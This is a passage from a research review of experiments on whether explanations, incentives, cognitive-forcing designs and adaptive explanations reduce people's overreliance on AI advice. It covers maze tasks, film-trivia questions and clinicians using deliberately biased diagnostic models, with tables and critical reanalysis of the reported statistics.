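Both changes in looking were statistically significant, but the changes in seconds were not reliable. Some of the shift towards the suggestions was inevitable, because the explanations added text to that part of the screen. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people had less need to check the schedule once they knew the reason for a change. The explanations could equally have distracted people from problems in the schedule, much as the apartment formula seems to have distracted people from the extra bathrooms. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the suggestions had no known right answers. People accepted about as many suggestions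 with explanations as without.

An explanation can also make people look at the case for longer if it directs them back to it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinically trained people who could open a note on what to check in a chest X-ray with those who couldn't. When the AI was wrong about the X-ray, the people who could open the note looked at the image for longer.

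People may return to the evidence even without an explanation. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people judged whether factual claims were true while the supporting evidence was on the screen. Each person judged four claims without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. People fixated on the evidence fewer times with correct advice than with no advice, and they looked at it more with wrong advice than with correct advice. This is another form of selective checking, though the study varied only the advice and did not test what an explanation adds.

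| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people were more confident with advice than without it, whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice did no measurable harm, perhaps because people could compare it with the evidence in front of them. After each piece of advice, people also had to say whether they thought it was correct. Few real systems ask this, and the question may have made people check more than usual.

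Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict, from where people looked and for how long, whether they had judged a claim correctly. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, but so were the participants, so a program that always guessed "correct" would have done equally well. When the task was to rank correct decisions above incorrect ones, where guessing scores 50%, the models scored between 49% and 62%. The researchers describe gaze as a relatively reliable guide to accuracy, but these results show that it revealed little about whether people had judged the claim correctly.

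How gaze related to people's confidence and mental effort also depended on the advice. This is a problem for systems meant to detect overreliance on AI from eye movements, because a person who barely looks at the evidence may be careless or may have seen at once that the advice was right.

### When looking longer helps

In one experiment, people who looked at explanations for longer understood more. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), part of Wang's thesis, tested 277 people with a system that recommended films. Some saw an explanation of why the system had chosen a particular film, some a description of how it worked in general, and some both, while a control group saw no explanation. One combined explanation described how the system compared films with the user's profile and gave the film a 75% fit.

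People looked longest at the combined explanations and also understood the system best with them, both in their own opinion and by an objective measure. In a statistical analysis, longer looking accounted for part of the gain in understanding, but looking time had no such link with trust or with people's attitude to the system. Text-only combined explanations modestly improved both trust and attitude. This benefit disappeared when the researchers added illustrations, even though people looked at the two versions for about the same time.

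The experimenters assigned the explanations at random, but not how long people looked at them. A combined explanation contains more information, so people would probably look at it longer and learn more from it even if looking longer didn't itself help them learn. People who were more interested in the system may also have read more carefully and remembered more. It is plausible that looking longer improves understanding, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the benefit of the combined explanation.

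The task also suited explanations. Participants had to understand how the recommender worked, and the text described this, so reading it could directly improve their answers. In the student dropout task, people needed to know whether a particular prediction was wrong, and they could have read all 270 words about grades, fees and family background without finding out. To test whether closer reading helps people catch errors, experimenters would have to vary how closely people read and include explanations in which a careful reader could find the mistake.

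## Experiments that change the effort or reward of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits a maze led to, and gave them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were about as accurate, at 83.5%. The main explanation was a coloured line from the start to the exit the AI had chosen. The line followed an open path when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong, so any careful reader could find the mistake.

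In most of the experiments, participants practiced before the test by solving a few mazes alone and then several more with the AI, which made some errors. They learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct, but got no feedback during the test. Most experiments paid a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. The five experiments had 731 participants in all, which is less than the sum of their separate sizes because the second and third reused groups from the first.

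### Harder mazes

The first experiment had 340 participants. Half solved small mazes (a 10 by 10 grid) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half solved large ones (50 by 50). Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw a line marking its suggested route through the maze. If people weigh effort against reward, the line should help most where solving the maze alone takes the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the line would make no difference in small mazes and would reduce overreliance in medium and large ones. They found a clear reduction only in the large mazes.

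The paper shows overreliance rates in graphs, while its tables give estimates from a statistical model. These estimates appear to be in log odds, and the table below converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. For example, a ratio of 5.7 would mean that the line reduced overreliance from 50% to 15%.

| Mazes and comparison | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
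| Small: answer only, compared with line | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium: answer only, compared with line | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Large: answer only, compared with line | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium: written directions, compared with line | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Large: written directions, compared with line | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Large, with bonuses: answer only, compared with line | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |
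| Large: bonus of 1 cent, compared with 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The result for large mazes is convincing, especially since the fourth experiment found it again with new participants. The evidence that the effect depends on difficulty is weaker. In medium mazes, the best estimate was also a reduction in overreliance, but the interval includes no effect. In small mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues count their prediction of "the same" overreliance as confirmed, although the interval is so wide that the line could have helped a great deal or done harm. The intervals for medium and large mazes overlap, and they report no direct test of whether the line helped more in large mazes.

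Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the line's effect in large mazes to depend on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but it did not. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, the line made less difference to people with a high need for cognition. Perhaps those people were already checking without it, but testing this would require a new experiment.

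### Clearer explanations

For the second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited another 170 people and gave them the AI's route as written directions. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with the directions as with the line. The directions described the same route, so the difference probably comes from the work of following them. But the people who saw the line had taken part in the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to an explanation, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

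The third experiment tried to make errors impossible to miss. For 16 new participants, the line stopped at the wall it would have crossed. For another 15, the line turned blue after crossing the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, while every other group showed overreliance. Each person in the blue group saw only about three wrong answers, however, so the true rate of accepting them could still be around 6%.

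The experiment is less useful as a model for real explanations, because the line turned blue only when the AI was wrong and so worked as an error alarm. Designers who could build such an alarm for a real AI could use it to withhold the wrong answers. The experiment does show that people will reject an answer once they can see that it is wrong, which is evidence against the idea that overreliance is a fixed habit.

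### What people will do for money

The fourth experiment used large mazes and 114 participants, half of whom saw the line. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other half. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.5 times as high at the lower rate. This supports the cost-benefit account, but the analysis combines people who saw the line with people who didn't. The higher bonus may have led people to read the explanation more carefully or to solve more mazes themselves.

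In the same experiment, showing the line reduced the odds of overreliance by a factor of almost 12. Making the answer easy to check reduced overreliance much more than raising the bonus fiftyfold did.

The fifth experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices, to find the amount at which a person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for the line in medium mazes than in small ones (95% interval 5 to 29). They also gave up about 19 credits more, worth roughly two cents, for the line than for written directions (95% interval 10 to 28).

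The ranking is plausible, but the prices are doubtful. The offer was supposed to fall whenever someone chose the explanation. Under the formula printed in the paper, however, a person who chose it every time would have seen the offer fall from 50 to 25 and then rise to 37.5. People may also pay for an explanation because it gets them through the maze faster, whether or not they use it to look for errors.

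### Where mazes differ from other tasks

The line through the maze contained a visible flaw every time the AI was wrong and never when the AI was right. Few real explanations have this property. Fok and Weld call the maze example "unusual" for this reason, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations.

During training, participants could learn from feedback that the AI made mistakes and that a line through a wall meant a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this phase because people in pilot studies behaved erratically before they got used to the AI. The results therefore describe people who already knew how to read the explanation. Someone seeing a heatmap for the first time at work may not have had this practice.

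The paper's appendix describes two earlier studies with a more realistic task. People answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage, where people could check it. Yet the experimenters saw no large effect and stopped both studies early, without reporting the figures.

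They suspect the hard version was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words. In one of the studies, at least 7 of the 17 people who saw the hard version without highlights said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation fits the cost-benefit account, but it was proposed after the results were known. If researchers can tell which tasks are hard enough only by seeing whether explanations helped, the account predicts very little outside the maze task.

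Helena Vasconcelos, who led the work, says developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task. "Maybe we need to build some," Vasconcelos told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, 2023).

### Pay for accuracy when the AI is usually wrong

A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money makes people more willing to decline. Their five experiments tested advice rather than explanations, so they are evidence about the reward for checking but not about whether explanations make checking easier. In all, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The experimenters chose questions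 that one language model almost always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, which paid nothing for accuracy, people without the AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the AI. The next three experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In the last of these, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

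| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", third experiment | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", fourth experiment | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", fifth experiment | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, third experiment | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, fourth experiment | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, fifth experiment | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

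With money at stake, people asked the AI for help less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in the third experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth). They also gave more correct answers. In the fifth experiment everyone saw the advice, so the gain must have come from people overriding it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If lookups explained the whole gain, stakes should also have helped people without the AI, but in the last two experiments they didn't.

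The stakes did not restore people's willingness to answer "I don't know". A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering paid only for someone at least 50% sure. In the fifth experiment, people with the AI and stakes were right 14% of the time and wrong about 79% of the time, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without the AI lost about 0.7 cents per question.

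Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants got no feedback that would have revealed this. Their certainty also rose from 37.7 out of 100 without the AI to 73.5 with the AI and stakes. Under these payments, answering is the right choice for someone who feels that sure. Trusting a chatbot wasn't absurd either, since the leading models that the experimenters tried were often right on five of the six questions. The mistake seems to lie in people's beliefs about the AI's reliability, which a larger bonus does not correct.

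### Pay with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested pay and feedback together. They gave 450 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot if they wished. The experimenters had secretly instructed the chatbot to be right on some problems and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right, while the other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

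| When people consulted the chatbot | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination gap | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

People became more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. Few of the explanations in earlier experiments had both effects. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people directly that the chatbot made mistakes.

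The task probably helped too, because people can solve a reasoning problem by thinking harder but can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle that way. On the one problem that people had to solve without the chatbot, pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on paid online work in general, which found that bonuses improve quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better answers.

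Shaw and Nave also made thinking harder in one experiment by limiting some of the 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. Under the cost-benefit account, time pressure would be expected to increase overreliance. Yet participants who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. This is only a rough test, because consulting a chatbot also takes time.

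### When higher stakes backfire

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite of what the cost-benefit account predicts. Fifty-two people looked at images of invented creatures made of blocks and decided which had a disease. An AI gave advice without explanations and was right on 28 of the 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at risk if accuracy fell below 75%. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus was at risk if accuracy fell below 90%.

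People with more at stake took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on an image were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. There was no such link in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure.

The groups were small. They also rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, so the difference in stakes may not have felt large. The payment rule may also have discouraged effort, because someone who doubted they could reach 90% had little reason to work harder on any particular image. The maze experiment, by contrast, paid for each correct answer.

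Holstein and colleagues paid some participants extra for working without the AI. The 180 participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the photograph. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

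| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted where people were better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses made people accept the AI's advice less often, but the drop was largest where the AI was more accurate than they were. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" a photograph and then entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus. This may be why accuracy hardly fell where people appeared to be rejecting good advice. It also means that the drop in acceptance overstates how much independent thinking the bonuses produced.

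Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy. The gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally far too small to detect with 60 people per group. They report it as highly significant, probably because of how their analysis weighted the data. The fall in acceptance, however, is large enough to be believable under any analysis.

### Cheaper checking in realistic work

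No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have repeated the maze result with a realistic task, a known rate of AI errors and explanations that differ in how easy they are to check. *WebXAII* (2025) comes closest in form. It rebuilt the maze study's screens and procedure to demonstrate software for running such experiments, but did not test the result again. A language model's explanations did help people catch errors on the law school questions, which is encouraging, but that experiment did not vary the effort of checking.

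Stronger evidence shows that effort affects what people do after they have looked at an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work. A worker may notice an error and leave it, so making errors easier to see may not be enough if fixing them is tedious.

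The reward for checking may also be higher in real jobs than in online experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people following automated advice too readily and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that resembled their work, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But specialists also know more, so the pattern cannot show that motivation made the difference.

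*HANSEL* (2026) describes a system that reduces the effort of checking AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites for a user. The system shows interactive views of the evidence behind an agent's answers. Participants using it finished checking without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 trials, compared with 2 of 42 with an ordinary interface, and they visited fewer web pages. These figures cover only the trials that participants answered correctly, so they show that checking became easier but not that people caught more of the agent's errors.

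## Experiments that make people think before accepting advice

A bonus makes thinking more worthwhile but leaves people free to skip it. Cognitive forcing makes thinking part of the procedure, for instance by withholding the advice until people have looked at the case. Such designs often reduce overreliance, but that does not by itself show that people have become better at spotting errors. Suppose people accept 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and a new design makes them reject, at random, a quarter of the recommendations they would have accepted. They now accept 60% of right recommendations and 45% of wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by 15 points, but the discrimination gap, the difference between the two acceptance rates, has also shrunk, from 20 points to 15.

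### Clicking, answering first or waiting

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on a task in which participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested which one to replace, and offered four substitutes, with the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. In a quarter of the cases, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. A careful person could catch this mistake by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

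The 199 participants each worked with two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. In two ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately, and one added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In another condition, participants had no AI help.

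| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All cases: found the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All cases: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient to replace about three times as often with designs that made them think before accepting advice as with ordinary explanations. They still did much better with no AI.

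The paper doesn't give separate figures for right advice, but they can be calculated from the table because the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. With ordinary explanations, people found the right ingredient in (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% of the cases where the AI was right. With forcing, the figure was 67%. The discrimination gap for this choice therefore grew from about 8 points (72 − 64) to about 19 (67 − 48), because forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice.

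Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on a quarter of the cases and lowered it by about five points on the other three quarters. People also still scored well below the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI.

The results are less encouraging for the full task, in which both choices had to be right. The same calculation suggests that when the AI's complete suggestion was right, people adopted it in about 46% of cases with ordinary explanations and 41% with forcing. When it was wrong, they adopted it in 30% and 26% of cases. The gap was about 15 points with either design. People who noticed the missing ingredient still had to find the best substitute, and few could do that without help.

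The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which one works best. Two-step experiments already use one form of forcing, because they ask people for their own answer first. New designs tested in these experiments therefore have to improve on a procedure that already includes forcing.

People in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they rated the task as equally difficult (2.84 and 2.86), and the small drops in trust and preference could be due to chance. These ratings only partly support the paper's conclusion that people least like the designs that help them most. The clearer finding is that people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could simply mean that trusting people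 follow bad advice, whichever design they use. Either way, satisfaction ratings would be a poor guide for choosing a design.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

A warning beside the advice is much easier to add than a 30-second wait. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a warning on 400 crowd workers, along with two designs that were more demanding. Each person answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o.

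One group saw the ordinary advice, which included an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlights on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. The fourth saw an argument with the answer left out, so people had to work out which option it supported. On the law school questions, the advice was right half the time. The figures below cover only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

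| Law school questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The highlights mostly made people accept less advice. Acceptance fell by 18 points for wrong advice and by 14 for right advice. Only the disclaimer both lowered acceptance of wrong advice and raised acceptance of right advice. It alone also produced a significant gain on the researchers' own measure, the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice.

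The evidence for this simple remedy is thin. The result (*p* = 0.04) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three designs, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the designs and ordinary advice. In the jar task, the disclaimer had no clear effect on discrimination. Each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

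Hiding the answer seems to have backfired in the jar task, where people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to find out what the AI recommended. If we count advice as accepted when people moved more than halfway towards it, people given ordinary advice accepted 80% of the estimates that would have improved their answer and 61% of those that would not. When the last step was missing, they accepted 45% of both. The change in the researchers' ratio was not significant (*p* = 0.1), but a plausible explanation is that people found the advice too much trouble to work out, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

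Spending longer on the advice did not reliably go with better judgement. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answers, people took nearly twice as long over the advice on the jars when it lacked the final step. The disclaimer, which had the best result on the law school questions, added little time. Across all four groups, people's confidence in their law school answers rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

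### Explanations without a recommendation

A more radical design removes the recommendation and leaves only the explanation, so that people have to reach a conclusion themselves. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in 2022 with decisions about nutrition. People learned more about nutrition from explanations alone than from explanations with a recommendation, and their decisions were no less accurate. But the AI's advice in that study was always right, so the results can't show how the design affects overreliance.

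In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested the design with an AI that made mistakes. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for fictional people, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, it might praise running for its intensity when the person needed to improve flexibility. Participants also answered questions without help before and after this task, which showed how much they had learned.

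In an experiment with 964 participants, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they also overrelied on the AI more. In an earlier experiment with 316 participants, learning and overreliance had almost no correlation (0.008). Neither result is what we would expect if people overrelied because they didn't think about the explanations, since a design that taught them more should then also have made them overrely less.

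Buçinca and colleagues conclude that a lack of engagement does not fully explain overreliance, because people may read a misleading explanation and find it plausible. This is an important qualification to their 2021 account, but the evidence is modest. Both differences in the larger experiment were barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and people with a high need for cognition did not show the pattern. The measure of overreliance also counted every wrong answer people gave when the AI's help was wrong, including mistakes they would have made alone.

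The result is still consistent with the idea that thinking harder helps only when people have something useful to think about. A person who reads that running is intense learns something true, but it gives them a reason to choose the wrong set. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects to cognitive forcing in general for a related reason. Even when such a design withholds the recommendation, it explains only the option the machine selected and doesn't help people weigh the others.

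Asking people to reflect has not clearly worked either. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. Accuracy did not improve significantly when people stated their own confidence (*p* = 0.67) or considered questions from the AI (*p* = 0.30). The abstract suggests that these designs may have lowered performance, but the reported results show only that they did not significantly raise it. With 18 people per design, the experiment could have missed a benefit or a harm. Accuracy did rise significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence.

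The paper's counts also show that people badly needed help deciding when to follow the AI, since they were about as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, the person corrected it 42% of the time (200 of 481 cases). When the AI was wrong and the first answer was right, the person gave up the right answer 46% of the time (94 of 203).

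### Need for cognition

Forcing people to think might help most those who already enjoy thinking. To check this, Buçinca and colleagues split the participants in their 2021 experiment into two groups at the median score for need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking.

| When the AI was wrong | Low need, ordinary explanations | Low need, forcing | High need, ordinary explanations | High need, forcing |
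|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Both choices right | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |

Forcing helped both groups about equally in finding the right ingredient to replace. On the full task, only the high group improved significantly. The discrimination gap for the first choice, calculated as before, grew from about 8 points to 24 in the high group and from about 7 to 13 in the low group. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen existing inequalities. The concern is reasonable, but they tested each group separately and don't report directly testing whether the benefits differed.

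With ordinary explanations, people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, followed the AI's wrong advice more often than people with a low need for it. The low group was not more discerning, since it chose some other wrong ingredient in 38% of these cases, compared with 16% in the high group. Still, the simple prediction that people with a high need for cognition will catch more errors failed here. They caught more only when the design made them stop and think, and they trusted and liked those designs less than the ordinary ones. The low group's ratings did not change significantly.

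When AI advice is offered only on request, some people rarely see it. In data that Buçinca and colleagues collected for their 2024 experiments, people with a high need for cognition clicked to see the AI's suggestion 52% of the time, and people with a low need only 21% of the time. Seeing less advice will reduce overreliance, but people also miss the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

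In a 2025 study with 474 participants, De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which leave people to complete the AI's reasoning. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes the effects of need for cognition in that study as similar to those that Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021. A difference between people with high and low need for cognition does not show whether partial explanations improve their judgement or only make them accept less advice.

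Other results show no consistent effect of need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan applications to decide, with various kinds of help, and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a high and a low need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that need for cognition did not change the effect of the line in large mazes. For explanations without a recommendation, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. People with a high need for cognition learned more from them in Gajos and Mamykina's study, but people with a low need for cognition learned more in the 2024 experiment.

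The results may conflict because personality matters most when people have to make an effort to get or use the explanation. Cau and Spano point to two music recommendation studies by one group of researchers. In the first, where people had to open the explanations themselves, need for cognition changed how the explanations affected their confidence. In the follow-up, where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived them. The difference in clicking also fits this idea. Cau and Spano also suggest that the differences fade as tasks become more complex, but no experiment here varies both effort and task complexity to see which matters.

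In the loan study, counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, did improve overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than other kinds. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right, but it is less clear whether they also helped people reject its mistakes.

### Changing the help from case to case

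If forcing people to think slows them down and loses some of the benefit of correct advice, it makes sense to do it only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggested this in 2021 and tried a version of it in experiments in 2024. They used data from 142 people to train programs that chose, for each case, whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request, or nothing.

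People made more accurate decisions with the programs trained for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Two groups achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition scored 75%, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

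These gains do not mean that people had learned to recognise bad advice, because the programs had information on whether the AI was right in each case and often withheld its help when it was wrong. As with the maze line that turned blue, the system identified the bad advice for them. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a real system would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty.

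*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used people's reported trust in an AI, which a system could find out by asking. Participants worked through 30 cases, answering each alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and confidence score. After each case they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were laypeople answering two-option science questions, and others were doctors choosing between four diagnoses. The AI was right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

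Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis in the next. In cases where the doctor and the AI had disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then varied the explanation to counter each tendency. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, such as another diagnosis that fitted the symptoms. Srinivasan and Thomason measured the result by adding the overreliance and underreliance rates. This sum is 100 minus the discrimination gap, so a lower sum means a larger gap.

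In moments of low trust, the supporting reasons reduced the sum by 9% to 38% across the two tasks and the two versions of the AI. In moments of high trust, the opposing reasons reduced it by 19% to 36%. People's final answers also became more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Timing may therefore partly explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others.

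A pause also helped with the science questions when trust was high. The researchers made people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice, and the sum of the two error rates fell. When trust was low, they instead showed a message for ten seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. This did not help, perhaps because it gave people nothing new to consider.

These results are among the most promising for explanations, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and one person whose trust stayed low could contribute many of the low-trust cases. The explanations may also have changed whose trust later rose or fell, so the moments compared may have come from different kinds of people. The extra time to think may account for some of the improvement, because people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, while those who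 saw no explanation did not.

The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at each moment. Few people would agree to rate their trust after every decision at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from participants' earlier use of the AI, but none of their methods could accurately identify when trust was low or high.

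## Studies with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students who knew little about the task and lost little by being wrong. Doctors know much more about their work and are used to making decisions with serious consequences. According to Chen and colleagues' proof, people need some knowledge of the task before an explanation can help them tell whether an answer is wrong. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, explanations should work much better in medicine.

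### A visible flaw in the AI's reasoning

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with deliberately biased AI models. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with help from an AI that was biased for three of them. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

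Explanations were supposed to expose mistakes like that of one biased model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these older patients.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | AI's answer only | Answer and heatmap |
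|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of lost accuracy, and even that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, more than half of what was lost, so the evidence is less decisive than Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

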